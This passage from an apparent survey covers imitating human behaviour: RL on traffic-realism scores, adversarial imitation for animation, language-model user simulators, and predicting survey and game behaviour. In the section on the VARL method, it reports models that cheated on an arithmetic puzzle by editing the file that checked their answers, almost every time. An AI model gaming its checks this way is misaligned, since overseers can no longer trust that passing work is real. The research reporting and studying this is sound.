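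Reinforcement learning helped the weaker model more. A model trained with one imitation pass through the data improved from 0.7507 to 0.7642. A model trained with 32 passes improved from 0.7769 to a peak of 0.7818 after half a pass of reinforcement learning, then declined slightly. At its peak, it had closed about 9% of the gap to replayed recordings, which score 0.8293 on the same measure. Further imitation improved the weaker model more than reinforcement learning did, with the other 31 passes adding 0.0262 to its score, compared with 0.0135 from reinforcement learning.

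### Alternating between imitation and reward

Pei and colleagues combined the two approaches in SMART-R1. They first trained a SMART model by cloning, then with CAT-K, then by reinforcement learning on the realism score, and finally with CAT-K again. They repeated CAT-K because training for a reward can make a model forget some of what it learned from the recordings.

Their reward is simpler than RLFTSim's. They subtract 0.77, roughly the model's average, from the realism score of its rollouts. Training reinforces behaviour that scores above 0.77 and discourages behaviour below it, with a KL penalty as before. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of the updates, but it can make them less noisy.

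SMART-R1 reached 0.7858 on the 2025 leaderboard, compared with 0.7846 for a model trained with CAT-K alone. A separate test on 880 validation scenes shows what each stage contributed:

| Training | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Cloning only | 0.7725 |
| Cloning, CAT-K | 0.7734 |
| Cloning, CAT-K, CAT-K | 0.7730 |
| Cloning, CAT-K, reinforcement learning | 0.7740 |
| Cloning, CAT-K, reinforcement learning, CAT-K | 0.7746 |

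These differences are too small to show which order of training is best. RLFTSim reports a standard error of about 0.0003 on the full validation set of 44,097 scenes, which implies roughly 0.002 for 880 scenes. Testing every model on the same scenes removes some of that noise, but differences of 0.0006 could still be due to chance.

The choice of algorithm made a larger difference. PPO, DPO and GRPO, three standard methods for training language models, all made the model worse, with scores between 0.7611 and 0.7701. Basing the reward on recordings evidently does not guarantee that reinforcement learning will help.

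### Does a higher score mean more realistic traffic?

RLFTSim and SMART-R1 resemble the last stage of chatbot training, except that they calculate the reward from records of what drivers did instead of learning it from people's comparisons. Reinforcement learning is a way of optimising a policy, and different kinds of human data can define the goal. These two methods use demonstrations throughout.

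A model trained to raise a realism score can raise it without making its traffic more realistic. Testing on separate recordings rules out simple memorisation but not this problem, because a model can learn to exploit a flawed scoring formula in scenes it has never seen. *RLFTSim* itself calls the score a proxy for realism.

CAT-K provides the best evidence that the improvement is more than an artefact. It never uses the score as a reward, yet it raised the better of RLFTSim's two starting models to 0.7810, almost as high as the 0.7818 reached by optimising the score directly. A method that only trains the policy to recover from its own errors can therefore achieve most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues also applied CAT-K to a policy that controlled only the automated car, and the car's collisions fell by about a quarter.

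RLFTSim's experiments with other rewards show that a higher score isn't simply a matter of safer driving:

| Reward | Realism score | Collisions | Departures from the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% |
| Realism score | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% |
| Avoiding collisions and staying on the road | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% |

The hand-written reward in the last row produced the fewest collisions and departures but no gain in realism.

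The off-road figures, however, support the objection. Training on the realism score raised the score but lowered the simulated off-road rate from 15.14% to 14.71%, further from the 16.3% that Cornelisse measured in Waymo's recordings. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it fits the score's known bias against unpredictable lapses. The score's off-road feature accounts for about 60% of SMART-R1's lead over CAT-K alone.

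A better test would use a measure that the reward doesn't include, such as the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the 32 rollouts. Results on this measure are mixed. On the leaderboard, SMART-R1's distance was 1.29 metres, against 1.31 for CAT-K alone. But in the test of separate stages, reinforcement learning increased the distance from 1.40 to 1.42 metres, and RLFTSim's training also increased it very slightly.

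The objection is therefore strong against claims that rest on a few thousandths of a point, including the claim that reinforcement learning on the score produces more realistic traffic than CAT-K does, but weaker against the claim that correcting drift helps. Minute-long simulations would test both claims harder because errors would have more time to build up. Simulating traffic around an unfamiliar driving program would also test them harder, because the simulated drivers would have to respond to actions that no recorded driver faced.

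## Training against a classifier that separates human from machine behaviour

RLFTSim and SMART-R1 reward simulated traffic with a hand-designed formula, so a policy can learn to exploit the formula's faults. A reward that changes as the policy changes is harder to exploit. One way to get such a reward is to train a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates whether behaviour came from a person or from the policy, and to reward the policy when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as human.

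### How adversarial imitation works

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the standard method, GAIL for short. It repeats three steps:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and the program records the situations it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. The program trains the discriminator to tell these records from demonstrations.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards actions that the discriminator rates as human.

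The new policy then produces new rollouts, and the discriminator trains on those.

Like a reward model, a discriminator scores behaviour. It learns from records labelled as human or machine instead of from people's opinions, so its standard comes entirely from the demonstrations.

Retraining makes the discriminator harder to fool than the people in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, who often mistook a persona that used slang for a human. If a policy used slang more often than people do, a retrained discriminator would learn to associate slang with machines.

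Let D(s, a) be the probability of a human source that the discriminator gives when it sees action a in situation s. Training the discriminator raises the following quantity, and training the policy lowers it:

E_human[ln D(s, a)] + E_policy[ln(1 − D(s, a))]

The first average is over the demonstrations and the second over the policy's own rollouts. Ho and Ermon also allow a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, but they used it in only one of their nine tasks.

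With the best possible discriminator, this quantity equals a constant plus the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which adds up the KL divergences of two distributions from their average. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Here the distributions are how often people and the policy reach each combination of situation and action over whole rollouts, with later steps weighted less. Behaviour cloning compares only the actions, and only in situations that people reached.

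The difference matters for the car cloned from drivers in the left lane. Its policy has a log loss of only 0.01 on the recordings, yet the car spends nearly a third of a one-minute simulation in the right lane. No recorded driver was ever there, so a discriminator soon learns to classify a car in the right lane as simulated. The policy then receives little reward until it steers back, which it can learn to do by trial and error.

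Nobody has to demonstrate how to return from the right lane, but without demonstrations the policy can't learn from the discriminator how people do it. The discriminator classifies every action in the right lane as machine-made, so the policy scores best by leaving as fast as possible, even if it swerves. With DAgger, people could at least specify that they would check the mirror and drift across.

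In situations that people reach, GAIL and log loss have the same ideal result. A policy that reaches every combination of situation and action as often as people do must also choose its actions with the same probabilities. The policy can keep a mixture of behaviours because the reward isn't fixed. If a chess policy plays move A more often than people do, the retrained discriminator lowers the score for A.

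Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The demonstrators were trained policies, not people, so the results are evidence about copying in general. On the hardest task, making a humanoid figure walk, GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning did better than GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it needed about as much practice in the simulator as it took to train the demonstrators by reinforcement learning.

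### Learning a style of movement

Discriminators are particularly useful for animating physically simulated characters because they can be trained on movement alone. Such a character has to drive its own joints, but motion capture records only how an actor's body moved, not what the muscles did. The recordings therefore contain no actions for behaviour cloning to copy.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, built their system of *adversarial motion priors* on this idea. Their discriminator sees two consecutive moments of movement, described by the speed of the pelvis, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet. It learns to output 1 for motion capture and −1 for the simulated character. If its output is D, the style reward is

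max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²]

Movement that looks fully human receives a reward of 1, and movement that looks fully simulated receives 0. If the character's movements matched the recordings perfectly, the discriminator could do no better than to output 0 every time, which would give the character a constant reward of 0.75.

A separate reward sets the task, such as moving in a given direction at a given speed, and has the same weight as the reward from the classifier. Animators can therefore combine different tasks and styles. Trained on 18 seconds of someone shambling like a zombie, a character learned to shamble in whatever direction it was given. Trained on clips of walking and clips of punching, a character learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although no clip showed anyone doing both.

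Peng and colleagues tested whether such behaviour came from the recordings or from the task by changing the recordings and keeping the task the same. The character had to move at speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. Trained on 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running by eight actors, it changed gait as the required speed rose and scored 0.90 out of 1. With only walking clips, it walked even when it should have run, and scored 0.46. With only running clips, it couldn't go slowly enough, and scored 0.63. So the recordings supplied the gaits, and the style reward was strong enough to stop the character from inventing others.

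AMP copies a particular clip less exactly than older methods that reward a character for matching the clip moment by moment. Those methods had the smaller error on 18 of the 20 movements Peng and colleagues tried. *MimicKit* (2025), which compares several methods over five training runs each, also reports poor tracking by AMP and attributes it to the objective of matching a general distribution. This is a drawback for an animator who wants one specific backflip, but it matters less for human-likeness, since people don't repeat a movement exactly either.

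The goal is still narrower than matching a population, because an animator chooses the clips and the task reward affects how often the character uses each movement. The discriminator also receives too short a stretch of movement to detect patterns that take several seconds, so a character could scratch its head ten times in a row and still be classified as human at every moment.

### One policy for many movements

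AMP trains a new policy for each task. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy, Meta Motivo, on about 29 hours of motion capture. The policy receives a list of numbers that selects a behaviour, and a developer can calculate the right list for a new task without further training. Because the discriminator receives the same list, it checks whether a movement fits the recording that the list represents, not just whether it resembles something in the collection.

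The baseline was TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which trained a new policy for each task using only that task's reward. The tests included 45 reward-based tasks, such as jumping or moving forward, and 50 poses to reach. Fifty people watched clips of both systems attempting the same task and said which moved more naturally.

| Measure | TD3 | Meta Motivo |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 249.7 | 151.7 |
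| Success in reaching poses | 98% | 48% |
| Judged more natural, reward tasks | 4% | 83% |
| Judged more natural, poses | 6% | 69% |

TD3 earned far more reward, yet the viewers thought the two systems completed the reward tasks about equally often. A reward for moving forward specifies little else about the movement, so TD3 learned whatever movements scored best.

The experiment shows that motion capture made a large difference, but not how much of that difference was due to the discriminator, because the two systems also differ in other ways. The comparison was also an easy one for Meta Motivo, since the other system had no human movement in its training data. Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their character sometimes moves unnaturally, especially when it falls or stands up.

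### Adding a discriminator to language-model training

Language models learn to solve mathematics and programming problems through reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Like a reward for moving forward, these rewards don't specify style. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a discriminator. Their story-writing model became less varied when trained only to win comparisons.

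The VARL method calculates the reward for an answer by multiplying two numbers. The first is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The second is the discriminator's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. Only correct answers are rewarded, and the reward is higher for those that look more human. Of the model's answers, the discriminator trains only on the correct ones, so it can't rely on mistakes to distinguish them from the demonstrations.

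Damani and colleagues first tried VARL on fixing bugs, using 22,000 buggy Python programs and people's corrections to them. People usually change as little as they can. A model trained only to pass the tests learned to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the tests alone, and kept its edits close in size to human ones. Training on the human corrections alone gave small edits but little improvement in correctness.

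For a story to pass the check, a language-model judge had to rate it above a human story, so this experiment combines comparisons of quality with demonstrations. Training on the judge's verdicts alone gave more than half the stories an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and made about 30% of them overwritten. With the discriminator, almost none were overwritten, and the mix of tones and styles stayed much closer to that of human stories. Training with the discriminator raised the share of stories that beat a human story from 2% to 22%, slightly less than with the verdicts alone.

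These measurements of style deserve some caution because they covered much the same things that the training had rewarded. A language model sorted the stories by 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing, and the discriminator had been trained on another language model's descriptions of plot, style and tone. The stories still lost to human ones nearly four times out of five.

The third task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model could cheat by editing the file that checked its answer. Models trained on the check alone cheated almost every time. Adding a KL penalty left the cheating rate above 96% at every strength that Damani and colleagues tried. VARL reduced it to 1% and raised the share of puzzles solved honestly from 20% to 60%. Under VARL, cheating began to spread early in training but then died out, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it as the model's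 work.

The demonstrations for this task came from another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated. A faithful copy would have cheated about as often. A developer would want a rate of 1% here, but it is an imitation error, and simulated traffic with the same error would behave better than real traffic.

On the puzzle, Damani and colleagues also found that the two numbers need to be multiplied. When they added them instead, a cheating answer still earned the full reward for passing the check. On the bug-fixing task, it made little difference whether they added or multiplied.

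### Discriminators that use the wrong cues

A discriminator will use whatever difference most easily separates human from machine output, and that difference may be unimportant. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator the full text of each story, it relied heavily on length. The model changed the length of its stories in response, the discriminator adjusted, and the length kept oscillating while quality suffered. Giving the discriminator short descriptions instead of the full text largely solved the problem.

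Length matters, because a model that writes stories twice as long as people do is not writing as people write, but here it outweighed every other difference. A developer decides which aspects of human behaviour the policy should copy by choosing the discriminator's input, and the demonstrations set the standard for those aspects only. Leaving out too much is also a mistake. When Peng and colleagues removed joint and body speeds from the input, a character that should have learned to roll sometimes held a fixed pose on the ground.

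Other cues come from faults in the recordings. To use motion capture for a robot, developers have to fit the actor's movements to the robot's body, which can make the feet slide along the floor or sink into it. A robot that obeys the laws of physics can't reproduce these faults, so the discriminator can always use them to identify the recording. Waymo's false collisions caused a similar problem because they were also errors in the record that became part of the standard.

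Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, deal with this by training two policies at once. The first follows the motion-capture clips as closely as it can in a physics simulator. The second learns the task, and the discriminator compares its movements with those of the first. Both sets of movements obey the same physics, so the discriminator's examples no longer contain the sliding feet seen in the clips. Those examples are no longer recordings of people, though their style still comes from such recordings. In simulation, the discriminator's scores for the two policies converged instead of staying apart. A 42-kilogram humanoid robot used the resulting policies to walk, climb onto boxes and do a flip.

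### Unstable training and loss of variety

A discriminator can also be too accurate to provide a useful reward. Early in training, a simulated character moves so badly that the discriminator may classify every movement as artificial with near certainty. A stumble that is nearly a step then earns the same reward as a collapse, so the reward doesn't indicate how the policy should improve. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same weakness, because it is at its maximum whenever two distributions don't overlap, however far apart they are.

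Developers limit the discriminator in several ways. Peng and colleagues penalise it for reacting sharply to small changes in recorded movements, and found this penalty the most important part of their design. Without it, performance swung widely during training. Damani and colleagues update their discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest answers is below 80%. They also take half of its machine-made examples from earlier in training, because a discriminator that receives only recent ones can stop detecting old faults and let the policy return to them. They say these measures reduced the instability but did not remove it.

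Loss of variety is more surprising, since the discriminator should penalise a policy for overusing any behaviour. Suppose half the recorded movement is walking and half is running, and the policy only walks. Walking is then twice as common in the policy's rollouts as in the recordings, so the best discriminator gives it a one-in-three chance of being human. Running would score close to 1, but training can't reinforce running if the policy never tries it, and small changes to its walk don't raise the score.

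Peng and colleagues report this problem with large and varied collections of clips. They also found that a character learning a front flip tended to shuffle forwards instead, which kept it from falling. They start each practice attempt at a random moment in a recorded clip, which can put a character in the middle of a run before it has learned to run, but this evidently doesn't always prevent such failures. Meta Motivo's list of numbers lets the discriminator detect that a particular movement is missing. When Tirinzoni and colleagues withheld the list from the discriminator, the policy reproduced recorded motions less accurately.

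### Replacing the discriminator

Discriminators are still commonly used, for instance in *RoboStriker* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to box. But a discriminator learns to recognise the faults of one policy, so developers have to train a new one for every policy. *FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a model of human movement once, in advance, and leaving it unchanged.

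The model takes the robot's last fifth of a second of movement, adds some random noise, and reconstructs it as something closer to the recordings. The closer the policy's movement is to the reconstruction, the higher its reward. The model can also receive information about the situation. In tennis, this is the place where the racket should meet the ball and the time left until then, since a well-formed swing is useless at the wrong moment. With this information, one policy learned both forehand and backhand strokes and performed them on a real robot. Neither a policy trained on the task reward alone nor one whose movement model received no information about the ball learned both strokes.

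Using a frozen model removes the contest between two networks, which is a main source of instability, but it also removes the correction for overused behaviour. Once its scale is set, the reward is fixed, so the earlier argument about fixed rewards applies. A character that always walked with the same natural gait could earn nearly the full style reward, even if the recordings contained many gaits. This lack of variety would be a problem for a crowd of simulated pedestrians, though it hardly matters for a robot that plays tennis.

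## Language models that play users and characters

Chatbot developers need simulated users for much the same reason that car developers need simulated traffic. A recorded conversation is of little use for testing a new assistant, because the user's second message responded to what the old assistant wrote. Real people can respond to the new one, but they are slow and expensive. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), each conversation between a person and an assistant cost $5 to $7, while each simulated one cost about ten cents.

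### Why an assistant makes a poor user

The usual method is to tell an assistant, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, to act as a user with a certain goal. The assistant is trained to write complete, polite and well-organised answers, and it keeps writing this way in the new role. Real users type as little as they can, and often mention a requirement only after the first answer has missed it. When Dou and colleagues told GPT-4o to play someone asking for help with a maths problem, its messages averaged 88 words, compared with 16 for messages from people.

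Prompted assistants also rarely end a conversation, while people usually leave without comment once they have what they need. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) told several assistants to output an end marker when the user's goal was met, then compared where they stopped with where real users did. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both early and missed endings, the assistants scored between 1 and 15.

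In another of their tests, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the other party replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, slipped out of the role and offered an answer about 61% of the time. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did so 20% of the time, so a more capable assistant doesn't necessarily simulate users better.

### Training on the user's side of the conversation

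Naous and colleagues used behaviour cloning to build a user simulator, UserLM, training it on what users wrote instead of what assistants wrote. The data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and people in 192 countries. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details. A network with 8 billion parameters then learned to predict the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far. After the assistant's last reply, the correct prediction was an end marker.

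A developer needs the summary to direct the simulator towards a particular task, but it has to be vague because a simulator that receives all the details just repeats them.

| Measure | GPT-4o acting as a user | UserLM | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Ending where the real user did (0 to 100) | 1 | 64 | – |
| Not answering its own question | 39% | 94% | – |
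| Refusing a change of subject | 71% | 95% | – |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote it | 3% | 80% | 90% |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Detectors of AI writing mainly recognise the style of assistants, so a high score shows that UserLM doesn't write like one. Log loss is a more direct test. On a separate collection of conversations, UserLM's log loss was about 2.0 per token, equivalent to assigning a 13% probability to each token the user wrote. The best prompted assistant in this test had a log loss of about 3.0, equivalent to 5%.

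UserLM also did better when its training started from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, than when it started from an assistant model. Naous and colleagues suggest that assistant training moves a model away from how users write, and that training on user messages then has to undo the change.

In a test of whether the choice of simulator matters, GPT-4o helped simulated users with 65 maths and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. UserLM repeated itself, varied its pace and often added demands that were not in the task, such as a name for a function.

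The lower score may well be more realistic, but the experiment can't show that because no real users attempted the same tasks. A simulator that explained its problem badly would also lower the score. UserLM passed on about 76% of the information in each task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and its output needed some filtering to make up for its small size.

### Judging a simulator by the assistant it trains

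*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) got around this difficulty by training assistants with different simulators and testing the assistants on people. Every assistant started as the same 3-billion-parameter model, and only the simulator used to train it differed. Each assistant talked with its simulator for up to five turns, two language-model judges scored the conversation, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring replies more likely. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model told to act as a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat.

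In the final test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. At each turn they chose between two assistants' replies, shown side by side. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the starting model and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won only 50.6% against the starting model, so that training brought no detectable benefit.

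Suh and colleagues compared more simulators on WildBench, a set of real requests, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain:

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1% |
| Role-playing | 53.6% |
| Role-playing after a real first message | 56.6% |
| Role-playing with personas | 57.7% |
| Role-playing with personas, larger and newer model | 59.2% |
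| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned on real users, larger model | 64.8% |

Personas, such as an instruction to be impatient, helped but didn't close the gap. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was greatest in creative writing and disappeared in maths and coding, where success depends less on how the assistant handles the user.

The advantage also grew as conversations got longer. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the conversation soon reached situations that a role-playing user would never have produced, and the assistant trained with role-playing got worse faster. Suh and colleagues compare this to the compounding errors of cloned policies.

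The results for larger simulators suggest that the fine-tuned simulator helped because it was realistic, although its variety and difficulty might explain the benefit instead. Larger fine-tuned simulators predicted real users' messages better and also trained better assistants, while the gain from a larger role-playing model was not statistically significant. The comparison involved only three sizes of fine-tuned simulator, and all the assistants were small.

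Judgements of quality and demonstrations had separate jobs in this experiment. The judges' scores defined a good assistant, and the recordings defined a user.

### Describing the user in the prompt

Dou and colleagues found that prompted simulators do much better when given a detailed description of the person they are playing. They collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine assistants on a maths problem or a document, then rated the assistant. A simulator held similar conversations with the same assistants, and GPT-4o rated those. If the simulator is a good stand-in, the two sets of ratings should rank the assistants the same way.

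With a plain prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. With a profile of the user, it rose to 0.77 and 0.70. A profile could cover what the person knew, what kind of document they wanted, how long their messages were and whether they pushed back on suggestions. GPT-4o's ratings of the human conversations had a correlation of only 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents with people's own ratings, so the best simulators were probably not far from the highest correlation this method allows.

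For maths, profiles that described only how the user interacted worked best, and adding more traits made the simulator follow each of them less reliably. The simulator also had trouble making grammatical mistakes and writing in fragments when the profile called for them.

This result still depends on demonstrations, because GPT-4o wrote each profile from the real person's conversation. The simulator was given that person's behaviour as a description in the prompt instead of being trained on the recording. Suh and colleagues drew their personas at random from a prepared list, which may be one reason personas helped them less.

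### Scoring replies and predicting them

A developer with recorded conversations could also train a simulator by reinforcement learning, using a judge that compares each reply with the real one. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) tried this on a collection of short everyday dialogues. The judge, another language model, gave points for expressing the same meaning as the real reply and for including all its information. The paper compared this method with behaviour cloning, and tested both with and without having the simulator write out some reasoning before it replied.

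Recordings of people contain replies but not thoughts, so cloning with reasoning requires the model to write the thoughts itself. It writes several possible thoughts, and the program calculates how probable the model finds the real reply after each. Reinforcement learning favours thoughts that make the real reply more probable, and cloning trains the model to predict that reply after a thought. The average log probability of the reply can't exceed the log of its average probability, so raising the average log probability raises a lower limit on how well the model predicts people.

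| Training | Log loss on real replies | Comparisons won against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | 4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | 10.2 | 0% |
| Cloning | 1.72 | 47.25% |
| Cloning, with reasoning | 1.24 | 49.75% |

For the last column, two people judged 100 examples and chose the reply that seemed more natural and appropriate. A perfect imitator would be chosen half the time.

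The judge's scores rose throughout training while the replies got worse. A long reply full of reassurance and detail is likely to include whatever the real reply said, so it scores well even though hardly anyone talks like that. Reasoning helped the model find such replies sooner.

### Preference training and predicting people

To isolate the effect of preferences, Yuan and colleagues used answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people both write the answers and vote on them. They trained copies of a model on the same answers, weighting them either equally or in favour of the popular ones. Favouring popular answers made the model worse at predicting answers it hadn't seen. Favouring unpopular answers also made it worse, as did assigning the unequal weights at random in all 40 trials. The damage therefore came from the unequal weighting itself, and people's preferences only determined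 which answers the model overproduced.

They then tried DPO, a common method that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the model had already learned to imitate these writers, DPO moved its answers further from the writers' answers in all four tests. When the model started as an ordinary assistant, DPO moved its answers closer in three of the four. People had written both answers in every pair, so the pairs also served as demonstrations.

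Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, looked for the effect in a much wider range of behaviour. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people saw strings of letters such as "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for a word and another for a non-word. A language model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns probabilities to what the participant might do next.

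Base models nearly always had a lower log loss than assistants made from them. The differences were small (0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason), but they have grown. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The assistants' most probable response was also right less often, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

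Shapira and colleagues found that base models predicted play in bargaining and similar games better overall, but that assistants did better in the first round of three of the four kinds of game, before the players had any history with each other. Assistants also did better in 62 of 90 comparisons on choices between simple lotteries.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) may explain much of the disagreement. It tested how well 45 models predicted the distribution of a group's answers to questions from 20 surveys and experiments. Instruction training improved scores by up to 40 points out of 100 when people largely agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as they disagreed more. It disappeared at a level of disagreement equivalent to about a 75–25 split on a yes-or-no question, and beyond that the base models did better. Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, the instruction-trained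 versions did better overall.

Part of the assistants' advantage may come from how Hu and colleagues obtained the predictions. They took a base model's probabilities for each option directly but asked assistants to state percentages, which worked much better for assistants than the direct method. However, an assistant that correctly states that 30% of people would reject an offer may still accept every time when told to act as a person. For a multiple-choice question, a program can sample from the stated percentages instead. This doesn't help much with simulated conversations, because nobody can list percentages for every message a user might type.

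Strong assistants can now predict a population's survey answers well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a small model built for the purpose with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which received a few examples in the prompt. On new questions, about 4.7% of respondents would have had to change their answers to match the small model's predictions, against 3.3% for Opus 5.5. The small model was slightly better at predicting which way groups differ. Outside researchers can't compare Opus with its base version, so they can't tell from this result whether preference training helped or hurt it.

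### Models trained on experiments

Further training can also make a model more like people if its target is people's behaviour. Centaur is a Llama model fine-tuned on an earlier, smaller version of Binz and colleagues' collection, which held records of roughly 60,000 participants. Binz and colleagues found that this fine-tuning improved the model's predictions of people by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments outside its training data, about twice the typical loss from assistant training.

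Centaur did less well on SimBench, which covers a broader range of questions. It scored 8.5, better than its base model but only about half the 16.6 scored by the ordinary assistant version of the same model. According to Hu and colleagues, the assistant gained on questions where people agree, while Centaur kept the base model's ability to predict disagreement. Nobody has yet combined the two advantages. Yuan and colleagues had more success with open-ended writing. Training an assistant to imitate human answers made the length and variety of its own answers more human, even on a website it hadn't trained on. Preference training that favoured human answers over the model's own worked less reliably, although in theory such pairs can specify the distribution of human answers.

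### Agents built from interviews

These models predict what people in general do. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated particular people in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study since revised with newer models. An automated interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their lives and opinions and following up on their answers. The researchers then put each transcript in a prompt and told Claude Opus 5.5 to answer as that person. They took the test questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and removed any that the interview had effectively asked already.

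| Source of the prediction | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The fine-tuned model was smaller and had been trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. With only basic facts about each person, it scored 62.2%, so most of the gain depended on more detailed information about the individual. Much less than two hours of interview may be enough, since removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

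An earlier version of this work is known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is the agents' accuracy as a proportion of how consistently people matched their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the agents got right. By the same calculation, combining interview and survey answers now gives about 92%.

The interviews didn't help predict choices that involved real money. In five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, the prompted agents predicted individuals about as well as guessing the average for everyone. The fine-tuned model had a smaller average error, but it predicted the same answer for nearly everybody. A model can score well on average error while ignoring variation, as it can on move-matching accuracy in chess.

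Agents that answer accurately as individuals can also misrepresent the population as a group. Agents built from basic facts varied only 70% as much as real people did, while those built from both interviews and survey answers varied 87% as much. In five psychological experiments, the agents built from basic facts exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the others by 4.9. Because the effects would look larger than they are, a researcher who used either kind of agent to plan a study would recruit too few participants.

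### Plausible characters and accurate ones

A model can write a convincing character without predicting what the real person said. In one of Gandhi and colleagues' dialogues, a mother talking to her sick child decides to take the child to the doctor and asks about a bruise. In the model's version, she promises to call the doctor and stay at home. A reader could believe either version, and a judge asked which sounds more natural has no reason to prefer what the mother actually said.

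Personas show the same difference. An instruction to be a slangy introvert helped GPT-4.5 pass for a person in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, but Binz and colleagues found that telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details barely changed how well it predicted that participant's responses. In Park and colleagues' study, even agents given a paragraph that people had written about themselves predicted those people's answers hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. Agents built from basic facts agreed with the person they represented 61% of the time, but with an agent that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time, so they were mostly playing a generic American with a few details attached.

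Accuracy on a questionnaire doesn't guarantee a convincing character either. *Identity from the Outside* notes that nobody in the interview study tested whether an agent could pass for its original in conversation, let alone with someone who knew the person well. A bereaved family or a close friend would notice things that surveys don't cover. An invented character has no original to match, so its author can only check whether readers or players find it convincing.

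## Game characters and whether players can tell them from people

A person playing a video game looks at a screen and acts through a controller, or a mouse and keyboard. Developers can record the screen and the player's inputs for behaviour cloning, with the latest image as the situation and the inputs as the actions.

### Characters trained on recorded play

In 2021, Tim Pearce and Jun Zhu trained a network this way to play Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a shooting game. They collected about four million images of people playing on online servers and a smaller set of recordings of experts. The network played about as well as the game's built-in opponents on medium difficulty, but in a more human style. Good players beat those opponents easily, so the network seems to have learned people's style more fully than their skill.

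The internet has plenty of video of people playing games, but most of it doesn't show which buttons the player pressed. NitroGen, a network that researchers at Nvidia and several universities released in December 2025, was trained on videos in which players display a picture of their controller, with each button lighting up as they press it. A program read the button presses from 40,000 hours of such video, covering more than 1,000 games, and the network learned to predict them from the images. After further training on a game it hadn't seen, NitroGen succeeded up to 52% more often than a network trained from scratch.

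NitroGen reacts to what is on the screen, so it can fight or jump well but can't follow a long plan. Its evaluation measured how many tasks it completed, which is weak evidence of whether it plays like a person. It also copies players who show their button presses to an audience, and they are probably keener and more skilled than most.

Researchers usually find out whether a character seems human by asking people. Like other measurements, these answers can be noisy or biased.

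### Judging opponents during play

The BotPrize contest ran for five years in Unreal Tournament 2004, a game in which players score by shooting each other. Bots played against one another and about the same number of people. Each player carried a "judging gun" to tag opponents as human or bot, and a player's humanness rating was the share of tags they received that marked them as human.

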